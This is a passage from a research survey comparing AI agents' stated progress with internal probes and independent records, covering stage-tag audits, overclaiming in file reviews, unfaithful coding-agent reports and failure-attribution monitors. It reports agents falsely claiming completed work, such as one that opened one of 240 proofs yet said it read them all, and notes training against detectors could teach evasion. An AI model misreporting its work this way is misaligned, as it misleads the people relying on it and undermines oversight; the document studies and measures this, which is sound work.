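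Three decisions illustrate this more directly. In each, the agent tried to walk into a wall, although the same model, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked. But the model may have worked this out only when asked. So these cases show that a model can report correctly and still act badly, but not that the information was active when the agent acted.

Okcu and colleagues also compared edits to the written reasoning with edits to activations. They stopped the model partway through its reasoning and added a sentence asserting that its second-choice move was correct. When the model's confidence in its eventual move was below 70%, it switched every time. When its confidence was at least 95%, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its preference in 9.6% of cases.

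Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector. Replacing the whole hidden state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with the state from another decision redirected the model in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

These comparisons favour text, but the interventions aren't equivalent. The added sentence names a move, and every layer can process it. The activation edits leave the earlier reasoning in place, so the model still has access to its original plan. A probe at the edited site could also predict how firmly the model had decided rather than which move it preferred. Okcu and colleagues therefore say their negative results don't show that the model fails to use the encoded information.

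Reasoning text can drive an action even if it states the choice only after the model has settled on it. When forced to answer early, the model typically settled on its final move about halfway through its reasoning. In 753 decisions, the text also clearly committed to that move, usually hundreds of tokens later.

### Silencing the "value neurons"

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used ablation instead of steering. They trained a small two-layer probe to predict from a model's hidden state whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe stayed accurate when they kept only the hidden-state numbers it weighted most heavily, fewer than 1% of the total. They call these numbers "value neurons".

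In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, setting the top 1% of neurons (the value neurons) to zero in one layer at a time reduced accuracy on competition maths from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. In one layer, accuracy fell to 1.2%. Average accuracy was 74.6% after silencing the same number of random neurons and 76.4% after silencing neurons chosen by a probe for the next token.

To see whether the damage was specific to reasoning, they also tested the model on factual questions, using value neurons from its second layer.

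| Benchmark | Type of task | Unmodified | Value neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The model's reasoning evidently depends on these neurons, but this may be because they carry other information a solution requires, not because they estimate success. The difference in answer length could also explain some of the contrast with factual recall. If silencing the neurons caused a fatal error at one token in 500 on average, a five-token answer would avoid such errors 99% of the time and a 500-token solution only 37%.

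Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary. They say that training the probe on other answers might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons might overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Silencing several other kinds of unusual neuron or weight did less damage than silencing the selected neurons, which makes this overlap a less likely explanation for the damage but doesn't rule it out.

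They also describe "dopamine neurons", which predict how much a paragraph of reasoning raises or lowers the chance of success. When software used this prediction to choose among four possible next steps, three models averaged 72.3% on MATH500, compared with 66.1% with random choice. Because the software uses the signal, the gain doesn't show that a model would use it when working alone.

A more direct test of the value neurons would measure behaviour that should depend on an estimate of success. Researchers could silence the neurons just enough to disturb that estimate without impairing the model's arithmetic, then check whether the model still abandons a failing approach.

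## Audits of agents' own progress reports

An audit of progress reports needs only the text the agent wrote and an independent record of what happened. Unlike probing and steering, it doesn't require access to the model's activations, which the companies behind the strongest models rarely give outsiders. An audit can establish whether a report is true, but not whether it is faithful to the information inside the model, which the auditor can't see.

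Reports fail for different reasons. If an agent writes "all documents safe" after the office disk failed overnight, and no command has accessed the disk since, the error is ignorance because the agent has no evidence of the failure. The same sentence is a misstatement if the agent's own log contains the command that deleted the contract. A format failure occurs when the agent omits a report that its instructions require or writes it in a form that the software can't read.

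### Stage tags in customer service

Wang and colleagues audited reports at every stage of a task. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer, and worked mainly with its 114 telecom tasks, such as fixing a slow data connection. They left the tasks unchanged and added one instruction, to end every message to the customer with one of their four stage tags: NEEDS_INFO (still gathering information), READY (about to act, nothing changed yet), POST_OBS (something changed, work left) or COMPLETED (nothing left to do).

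To find the true stage at a given message, software replays the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reads the resulting state, before it reads the agent's tag. If the agent has changed nothing, the state can't show whether it is still gathering information or is ready to act, so either tag counts as correct. A task counts as complete when it passes the benchmark's own checks. Twenty of the tasks also require the agent to transfer the customer to a human.

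Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks. Four of them wrote the tag in at most 10.1% of the messages that required one, and the other seven wrote it in at least 93.2%. The table shows how often five of these seven named the correct stage.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
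| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 nearly always wrote a tag mid-task, but the tag was usually wrong. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags were for a stage the agent had already left, and the rest marked the task complete too early. The reports also became less accurate as the work went on. GPT-5.5 was right in 21.7% of messages in the first fifth of the mid-task stage and 7.3% in the last fifth. In two thirds of its conversations with at least two mid-task messages, every mid-task tag was wrong.

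Some of these errors may come from ambiguity in the tags. Two of the descriptions fit an agent that has fixed one fault and is asking the customer about the next, because it has changed something but is still gathering information. The conversations in which every mid-task tag was wrong were concentrated in tasks with several faults, which is consistent with this explanation. But READY explicitly means that nothing has changed, and GPT-5.5 used it for both of its mid-task reports in one successful run.

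GPT-6 Astra made the opposite error. It never missed the mid-task stage, but it recognised fewer than half of the completed tasks. Its overall accuracy of 93% hides this problem because only 135 of its 1,091 messages came after completion.

Of those 135 messages, 18 followed a transfer to a human. Astra was wrong in all of them, perhaps because it took "completed" to mean that the customer's problem was solved. Another 42 came before the customer had confirmed the fix, and Astra was wrong in all of these too. It was right in 65 of the remaining 75. In the telecom tasks, the customer operates the phone, so the connection may work before the agent has any evidence that it does. Many of Astra's errors may therefore reflect ignorance or reasonable caution. The split is approximate because Wang and colleagues identified confirmations by keywords such as "works" and "thanks".

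Astra also failed on format because it wrapped every reply in JSON, a format for structured data. The tag was therefore no longer at the end of the message, and the strict scoring software gave Astra 0% at every stage. When a second scoring removed the wrapper, the same mid-task reports scored 100%. The table uses the second scoring for both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrapped about a third of its replies.

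Agents with out-of-date tags understate their progress, but other agents overstate it. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models as agents on household tasks in a simulator. At each step the agent listed the requirements it had met, and software compared the list with the simulator's state. Agents overestimated their progress much more often late in the task.

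In some runs, the simulator also made an action fail or undid earlier work, without an error message but usually with visible effects in the next image. The agents often reported progress when nothing had changed and missed setbacks. For example, if the task is to put a key on a table, dropping the key on the way is a setback. The office agent's deletion of the contract was also a setback, and a report that lists only achievements would leave it out.

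### A scripted test of reporting

In an ordinary conversation, the agent's own choices determine how many messages fall at each stage. Wang and colleagues therefore also built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support. The model receives a fixed history and writes only the next reply, and the software determines the correct answer before the model responds.

Each scenario has five checkpoints. Four require a report: when the agent is waiting for information, when it is ready to act, when one step is done and when everything is done. At the fifth, the agent should call a tool and write no tag.

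In one example, the user wants to move a meeting and notify the participants. The agent has moved the meeting but has not sent the notifications. It should now describe the next step and add the tag for unfinished work. Wang and colleagues separate four ways to fail:

- **No report:** the agent writes "Next: notify participants" without a tag.
- **An action in place of a report:** it sends the notifications straight away.
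- **A malformed report:** it writes the right tag but leaves off the closing mark.
- **A wrong stage:** it writes a correctly formed tag that says the task is complete.

Sending the notifications straight away may be what the user wants. It counts as a failure here only because the instructions require a report at that point, so an agent can score low on this test without being bad at its task.

Six of the seven models in the main test reported their progress more accurately once the task was finished than at the earlier checkpoints, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B was right 97.9% of the time at the end but 1.2% of the time when it was ready to act. GPT-5.5 was the exception, with scores of 54% to 58% at three checkpoints and 35% after the first step.

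Unlike on τ²-bench, few of the failures were reports of the wrong stage. Such reports made up at most 13.6% of replies after the first step and under 2% at the other checkpoints. Most of the decline came from agents giving no report or taking an action instead.

### Reminders, supplied stages and reasoning

Not knowing the stage explains little of the models' failure in StageIF. When Wang and colleagues put the true stage in the prompt, the results barely changed. For the six models with a clear gap between earlier and final reports, supplying the stage closed at most a sixth of that gap, even at the upper end of the margin of error.

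A reminder just before the reply helped slightly. The table shows averages across the seven models at the two checkpoints where the agent was ready to act or had finished one step.

| | No report | Action instead | Malformed | Wrong stage or other | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reminder | 25.4% | 48.1% | 10.7% | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| With reminder | 16.6% | 49.7% | 14.4% | 5.3% | 14.0% |

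Missing reports became less common, but the increase in correct reports was only about a third as large as that drop. The models were about as likely as before to act instead of reporting.

Reasoning before the reply didn't close the gap either. Wang and colleagues could verify that reasoning was switched on in four models. In those models, it changed the share of correct reports before completion by −12.5 to +7.5 points, while the gaps were 52 to 88 points. With reasoning, one model left out reports less often (20.6%, down from 36.9%) but more often acted instead of reporting (39.7%, up from 21.4%).

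When given the simple rule of including a tag only in the final reply, nine models complied 99.0% of the time on average. They had much more trouble with a rule that applied at some points and not at others. Most of the models also added a tag when the user thanked them after the task was over, although no report was due.

Wang and colleagues then asked models about the stage directly. In one set of conversations, three models had written useful replies without a tag. When asked in a separate request, the models named the right stage in 98.1% of 2,654 cases. But the right answer was always "needs information", so a model that always gave this answer would have scored 100%. The clearer result is that the models always gave a report when asked separately.

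When six models had declared a task complete while work remained, asking them again produced the same wrong answer in all 820 follow-ups. Removing the earlier tag from the conversation made almost no difference, so the models weren't just copying it.

The wording of the tags also matters. In another experiment, when the researchers withdrew the tool for an unfinished step and told the model that a different system would handle that step, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The user's task was still unfinished, but the model may have meant that it had nothing left to do.

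Wang and colleagues did not read activations in any of these experiments, so they can't tell whether the models represented the correct stage internally. When GPT-5.5 wrote READY after changing a setting, the report was false, but it may still have been faithful to the model's internal representation. Giving the model the true stage doesn't settle this, because the model may not have had that information before.

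Even a missing report can cause failures if software depends on it. In a further test, software ended a session whenever a required tag was missing. Missing tags stopped 22.7% of runs, while premature claims of completion stopped only 1.6%. Agents finished 40.8% of tasks under this rule, compared with 53.8% when the software handed control back whenever an agent made no tool call. Only the agents under the tag rule were told to write tags, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference.

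### Agents that claim to have finished

The final report often matters most to someone who delegates a whole task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' final claims with the environment state in 9,876 τ²-bench runs. In domains where only the agent can change the environment, agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs. The figure was 3% in telecom, where the customer also takes part in the work. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the customer provides an independent check.

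Other language models were poor at catching these false claims. Advani tried five as judges, and none reached an AUC above 0.65 on τ²-bench, partly because the judges relied on confident closing language. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks. However, it needs training data from the same kind of work, and it detects wording typical of failed runs rather than checking what happened.

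In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents had opened the files they were asked to review, which the agents' logs record. They gave 12 models five review tasks of 100 to 519 files each, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. The prompts also asked the agents to describe the scope of their review.

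The test counted a file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's context, whether the agent opened the file, found the line by searching or got it from a subagent (an agent it had delegated work to). Even by this lenient test, the agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The files fitted within the models' context windows, so lack of room doesn't explain this.

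A language model then judged how the agents described these incomplete reviews. According to its labels, the agents explicitly but falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of cases and did not mention the gap in 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues call both misleading. The share of misleading descriptions ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the judge labelled each incomplete run eight times, all eight labels agreed in 91% of cases.

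In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and wrote that it had read them all in full. In another run, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program. That was true, but it had not read 85 of them, and checking the report only for false statements would miss this omission.

These reports also concealed defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers at least knew there was more to check.

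Requiring agents to delegate part of the review to subagents reduced the number of misleading reviews, but made incomplete reviews more likely to be misleading. In an experiment with six models, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, while the share of those that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The total number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183 because many more reviews were complete.

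The high rates depend partly on the choice of tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and spread the evidence across them because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to demanding reviews and may not extend to everyday work.

### False claims in everyday coding

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations from ordinary use between software developers and coding agents. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or don't support it. They did not examine whether claims are faithful to the information inside the model, which is a different property.

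They found at least one such claim in 37.2% of 435 randomly sampled work reports. To see what kinds of claim go wrong, they separately collected 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

| Type of claim | Share of claims | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Reporting unfinished work as complete |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | Giving a wrong count or test result |
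| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | Presenting a guess as the cause of a fault |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Crediting a result to the wrong version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two types. They may overstate how common false claims of success are, since users are more likely to notice a program that still doesn't work than a wrong count.

In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to the main project, while the pull request took its changes from a contributor's separate copy, so the pull request hadn't changed. The agent discovered the mistake only after the user pointed out that the pull request still showed conflicts.

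Yang and colleagues used their list of error types to build FaithDetector, a checker that runs on GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into claims and compares each with the agent's earlier actions and their results. They tested it on 2,356 claims and compared it with a baseline, the same model given only a general request to find unfaithful claims.

| Method | Share of unfaithful claims found | Share of alarms that were correct |
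|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| General request | 59.7% | 78.8% |

The comparison with Advani's judges suggests that a language model can check a report fairly well if it looks for the evidence behind each claim, although the tasks and models differ. But FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and its score depends on the researchers' own labels. It also can't verify a claim when the records don't contain the evidence.

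### Which failures better training could mend

Format failures are the easiest to correct, often without training. Removing a wrapper made Astra's tags readable, and asking a separate question recovered reports that other models had left out. Training could also help, because software can check whether a required tag is present. But when agents act instead of reporting, it may be better to request the report separately than to train them to interrupt their work.

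Misstatements about an agent's own actions are the most promising target for training. The log lists the files the agent opened, so a training algorithm could compare that list with the report and reward an accurate account even if the review was incomplete. The reward would have to penalise omissions as well as false statements, or GPT-5.6 Terra's account of the 221 modules would receive the full reward. It would also have to give credit for real work, because an agent could otherwise avoid every error by claiming nothing. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector could teach agents to evade it.

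Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI used impossible tasks to try to train agents to admit failure, after its o3 model made false claims about its actions. The later GPT-5.6 models were nevertheless misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody tested the same models without this training, so it may still have had an effect. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the rest of training still rewards work that looks finished, but they did not test this.

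Better reporting can't supply evidence that the agent never obtained. The coding agent could have learned to write that it had uploaded the changes but not checked the pull request. To report correctly that the pull request hadn't changed, it would have had to check it. Similarly, if the office disk fails overnight, an agent that doesn't check again can at best report when it last saw the contract.

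## Stated and internal progress compared in the same model

Audits show that agents' stage reports are often wrong, but they don't show whether the activations contained a more accurate estimate. To find this out, researchers need to take a written estimate and a latent one from the same model and score both against the same labels.

Such a comparison can easily be unfair, because a probe learns from labelled runs and a model answering a question about its progress does not. Suppose the office agent writes "80%" in runs that succeed 30% of the time and "90%" in runs that succeed 70% of the time. Both answers are too high as probabilities, but anyone with the labelled runs could learn to convert 80% to 30% and 90% to 70%. Fitting a probe includes this kind of correction, so the probe may do better because of the labels rather than because of anything extra in the activations.

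### A probe and a progress bar

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained both stated and internal estimates of progress in three small reasoning models, Qwen3-0.6B, DeepScaleR-1.5B and Qwen3-4B. The label for both was the share of the reasoning already written.

The probe predicts which tenth of a trace a token falls in, so a token 37% of the way through belongs in the fourth bin. The training set covers 22,657 maths questions and the test set 2,518. For Qwen3-4B, the probe picked the right bin 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, and was off by 1.09 bins on average. On test traces of more than 16,000 tokens, which made up a quarter of Qwen3-4B's test traces, accuracy fell to 21.2% and the average error rose to 2.02 bins.

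For the written version, they fine-tuned the same models on maths solutions with percentages inserted at intervals, about every 250 tokens in the first version of the study. The training loss there is

L = (1/S) · Σ wᵢ · (−log P(xᵢ | earlier text))

where S is the number of tokens, and the weight wᵢ is α for tokens inside a progress marker and 1 for all others. If α is above 1, errors in the percentages count for more than errors in the solution.

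The percentages in that first version rarely fell, rose at similar rates in short and long traces, and often exceeded 100%. The revised study compares training with and without masking. Masking seems meant to keep a model from just extending its earlier percentages. It reduced Qwen3-4B's average error from 0.237 to about 0.16 on three maths benchmarks, and from 0.193 to 0.157 on BBEH, a collection of other reasoning tasks. It made little difference to the smallest model.

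The table compares the percentages from the masked models with two simple estimates. One divides the number of tokens so far by the average length of finished traces on the same benchmark or task. The other extrapolates from the last percentage the model wrote. For example, 40% at token 1,000 implies 2,500 tokens in total, so the estimate at token 1,250 is 50%.

| Model | Maths: written | Maths: average length | Maths: last percentage extended | BBEH: written | BBEH: average length | BBEH: last percentage extended |
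|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.281 | 0.226 | 0.291 | 0.256 | 0.031 | 0.260 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 0.218 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.251 | 0.064 | 0.257 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.162 | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.157 |

Qwen3-4B did clearly better than the average-length estimate on maths, but all three models did much worse than it on BBEH. The estimate is a check on the percentages and couldn't replace them in practice, because nobody knows the average length of finished traces in advance. The comparison with the extended percentages is more damaging. Each new percentage was hardly better than an extension of the one before, so the reasoning in between had added very little.

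Converting the probe's error of 1.09 bins to 0.11 does not show that it was more accurate than the written estimates, whose error was 0.16, because the two errors measure different things. If true progress is 0.21 and the estimate is 0.29, the probe's error is zero bins, while a written percentage would be off by 0.08. If the two values are 0.29 and 0.31, the probe is off by a whole bin and the written percentage by only 0.02.

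The two scores also come from different traces. The probe's score covers individual tokens in traces of up to 16,000 tokens, on questions from the same source as its training data. The written score comes from other benchmarks and covers only the points where a fine-tuned model wrote a percentage. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also compared probes and written reports at matched positions, but the results were mixed, so their study doesn't establish that either method is better.

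Fine-tuning can also damage the model, while fitting a probe leaves it unchanged. In the first version of the study, DeepScaleR's accuracy stayed at 63% on one maths benchmark after fine-tuning but fell from 80% to 62.5% on another and from 22% to 13.3% on a third. These drops may have occurred because the training texts were cut off at 2,048 tokens, when DeepScaleR normally reasons for much longer, rather than because of the progress percentages.

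Neither method can be perfect, because the same partial solution can have a long or a short ending. For Qwen3-4B, this causes a variation of 0.027, which is only about a sixth of the error in the model's written percentages.

The effect on the ten-bin score is larger. If average progress is equally likely to lie anywhere in a bin of width 0.1, a shift of 0.027 moves it into the next bin 27% of the time. A predictor that always gave the exact average would therefore pick the right bin about 73% of the time for Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3-0.6B, with a variation of 0.065, the same rough calculation gives 35%. The probe's 35.9% for Qwen3-4B is far below the 73% limit, so most of its errors have some other cause.

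### Naming the step that went wrong

Someone reviewing the failed office run would want to know that the damage happened at step 11. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find such a step in a transcript of other agents' work. It uses Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs, each labelled with the earliest step that caused the failure. One part of the benchmark has short runs, averaging 9 steps, and the other has long runs, averaging 29.

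They asked seven small models for the failing step, using three kinds of prompt. They also fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the end of each step, labelling the failing step 1 and the others 0. The probe's answer is the step with the highest score. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method found the failing step, using the best of the three prompts for each model. The "graft" columns show a third method, explained below.

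| Model | Short runs: prompt | Probe | Graft | Long runs: prompt | Probe | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 24 | 37 | 38 | 11 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 21 | 44 | 33 | 18 | 25 | 25 |
| Qwen 7B | 14 | 48 | 30 | 7 | 29 | 11 |
| Llama 1B | 21 | 37 | 35 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| Llama 3B | 22 | 46 | 35 | 7 | 29 | 25 |
| Gemma 1B | 14 | 43 | 24 | 4 | 18 | 21 |
| Gemma 4B | 11 | 44 | 22 | 7 | 21 | 18 |

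Random guessing would find about 11% of the failing steps in runs of 9 steps and 3% in runs of 29, so some of the prompted models did little better than chance. The probes did much better, and Zheng and colleagues call the difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

The evidence does not fully support that name. The probe was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, while the prompts included none. A probe can learn from such labels where failures usually occur without learning to recognise an error. Hidden states encode position, so if the labelled step tends to come early, a probe can score well by favouring early steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes crediting a method only if it beats the best of three rules that always pick the first, the middle or the last step. Zheng and colleagues compared their probe only with prompts,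 not with these rules.

Training a text-based judge on the labels can go wrong in the same way. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), fine-tuned judges beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points on one benchmark, largely because they had learned to detect where an agent's reasoning stopped. Adding task-related reasoning after that place lowered the judges' scores by up to 99 points.

Grafting tests whether the model can write down what its activations contain. Zheng and colleagues first use labelled runs to find "locator" heads, which are parts of the attention mechanism that attend mostly to the failing step. They then find "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number that the model writes. On a new run, up to five locator heads vote for a step, and the researchers add a vector to each writer head that makes the number of the winning step more probable:

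z ← z + β · (‖z_last‖ / ‖v‖) · v

Here z is the writer head's output, v is the direction that favours the chosen number, and β sets the strength. The fraction scales v to the size of z_last, the model's existing activity at that point.

Step accuracy rose above the best prompt for every model on both kinds of run, though sometimes by very little. The test sets appear to contain 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Qwen 7B's rise from 7% to 11% on long runs amounts to one more correct answer. On the same runs, its accuracy at the easier task of naming the responsible agent fell from 64% to 32%.

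Grafting shows that attention patterns contain usable information about the failing step. It is weaker evidence that the model has become better at reporting that step, because the added vector pushes the model towards a number that the locator heads have already determined. These heads act as a decoder that was selected using labels.

Stronger models found the failing step more often than any small model's probe did, even without labels. GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 52% of the short runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of the long ones. A supervisor who only wants to know where a run failed may therefore learn more by having a stronger model read the run than by using a probe on a weaker model.

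### Answers that come before the text

In the failure-attribution study, models gave wrong answers when asked. Models can also take a long time to write down an answer that they could already give correctly. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reasoning Theater* with two large open models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, many of which mainly require recall, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

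They cut each reasoning trace off at different points and tried to predict the model's final answer from what it had written so far:

- A trained probe used the model's activations for all the text up to that point.
- In forced answering, a prompt made the same model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and named the answer the model had settled on, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't show one.

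On MMLU, the probe and forced answering often predicted the final choice near the start of the trace, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. A difference near zero means that predictions from the text improved at about the same rate as predictions from the activations. The difference for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged noticeably behind its activations even on the hard questions.

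Difficulty also depends on the model. On MMLU, a probe could generally decode answers earlier in the reasoning of larger DeepSeek-R1 versions than of smaller ones. For the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

The share of text written can therefore be a poor guide, for a progress bar, to how settled the answer is. At token 300 of 1,000, a trace is 30% complete, but the answer may have been predictable from the first token. *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire's summary of its own research, reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident and using the probe's answer saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU at 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy.

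The probe was trained on MMLU answers. Forced answering involved no such training, but it also recovered many final answers early. In those cases, the model could state its final answer when prompted, before the answer appeared in its uninterrupted reasoning. The monitor's instructions may also explain part of the gap, since they allowed it to reply "N/A", while the other two methods always had to choose an option.

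Boppana and colleagues call this kind of reasoning "performative", but Goodfire adds that the word doesn't imply deception. A model may favour an answer and still be checking it. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces contained 0.020 changes of course per step, such as a reconsideration or a sudden realisation, compared with 0.045 in the others. So a "wait" in the text is some evidence that the model is uncertain about the question. But it doesn't reliably mark when the probe's prediction changes, and which of the two usually came first varied between models and question sets.

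Accuracy depended heavily on the type of probe. On MMLU, probes that pooled the activations of many tokens predicted the final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace. Linear probes on single tokens reached at most 32%, where chance was 25%. If the researchers had tried only the single-token probes, they might have concluded that the activations contained almost nothing beyond the text.

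### The probability of "True"

Developers can also use a model's output probabilities without having it write an answer. TOPReward, a method by Chen and colleagues, scores the probability the model gives to "True" after a statement that a robot's task is complete. It needs no probe or training.

The table compares it with Generative Value Learning (GVL), the earlier method that uses written percentages, on 33 robot datasets with 20 episodes each. The correlation measures how closely the order of the scores matches the order of the frames, and 1 means they match exactly.

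| Model | Written percentage: correlation | Average error | Probability of "True": correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | −0.02 | 0.500 | 0.53 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.396 | 0.87 | 0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.218 | 0.43 | 0.321 |

Neither method was trained for the task, so this comparison avoids the main problem with the failure-attribution study, but the two methods received different inputs. GVL receives the frames in shuffled order and has to infer where each belongs, whereas TOPReward scores longer and longer stretches of the video in the correct order. With ordered frames, a score that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect correlation, regardless of what the robot did. Rescaling the scores within each episode also lowers TOPReward's average error on successful episodes.

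TOPReward responds to the instruction as well as to time. On 150 successful episodes, the average log-probability of "True" was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%.

A second test measured how well the scores separated 150 successful episodes from 129 failures. With Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward reached an AUC of 0.939, slightly above the 0.930 of Robometer-4B, a reward model trained on robot data. GVL reached 0.728, but its score was the correlation between its written percentages and time, while TOPReward's score came partly from asking the model a direct yes-or-no question about whether the robot had completed the task. A fairer text baseline would have had the model write its answer to the same question.

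Written percentages may have done better with Gemini because its interface wraps every request in a chat template, the formatting that marks text as part of a conversation. When Chen and colleagues added such a template for two smaller models, the average correlation on three other datasets fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B. Gemini may also be better than the smaller models at writing numbers. Either way, TOPReward's advantage depends on the model and the format of the request, so a developer would have to test both before relying on it.

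### A tuned model and its base

The score in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, which compares an action's probability before and after reinforcement learning, is

A = β · log(π_tuned(action) / π_base(action))

where β is a constant that affects only the scale. The paper calls this score Progress Advantage. As a measure of how good an action is, it is exact only if reinforcement learning has found the best possible policy for its objective, which nobody can confirm for a released model.

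The researchers combined the scores of all the tokens in a run to predict whether the run would succeed. They compared this method with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The table gives the AUC for runs by four agents on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks.

| Agent | Airline: Progress Advantage | Airline: Sonnet 4.6 | Retail: Progress Advantage | Retail: Sonnet 4.6 |
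|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 0.865 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.678 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.715 | 0.864 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.799 | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

Progress Advantage beat the judge on most of the airline runs but did worse on most of the retail runs. Neither was trained on these tasks, but the researchers chose the best way of combining token scores for each application, which gives Progress Advantage some help from the labels. The paper reports that a single fixed rule for combining them still beat its other baselines. The judge is also a different model from the agents, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agents could have reported the same information themselves.

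In the more informative experiment, the agent attempts each task eight times, and the Progress Advantage score determines which attempt is chosen. A score that only measured task difficulty wouldn't help choose between attempts at the same task. On WebShop, 26.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's attempts succeeded, and at least one of the eight succeeded on 49% of tasks. The attempts chosen by Progress Advantage succeeded 42% of the time. For Gemma4-4B, the gain was much smaller, from 41.6% to 45% out of a possible 53%.

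These runs were already finished, so the result doesn't show that the score could detect a failure early. Picking from eight attempts also didn't always give better results than making one. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks, Gemma4-4B succeeded 48.5% of the time when it made one attempt and always chose the most probable word. It succeeded 43.3% of the time when it made eight attempts with more varied word choices and Progress Advantage was used to pick one.

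Progress Advantage needs a suitable earlier version of the model, which outsiders may not have. In a test with the puzzle game Sokoban, the researchers trained an agent themselves, so they had the exact model its training started from. With that model as the base, the method picked a successful attempt for all 64 starting positions. It did only 4.1 points better than a random pick when the base was a still earlier version, the kind developers more often release.

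### When the written side has labels too

Many comparisons outside agent research have the same imbalance as the failure-attribution study. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), trained linear probes predicted whether answers were correct better than the models' untrained statements of confidence did. On factual recall and logical reasoning, using the probes raised the AUC by 0.09 to 0.15 and nearly halved the calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and actual accuracy. Correcting the stated confidence with labelled examples could remove much of the calibration error, but it wouldn't change the AUC if the answers stayed in the same order. The probes' lead in AUC is therefore harder to dismiss.

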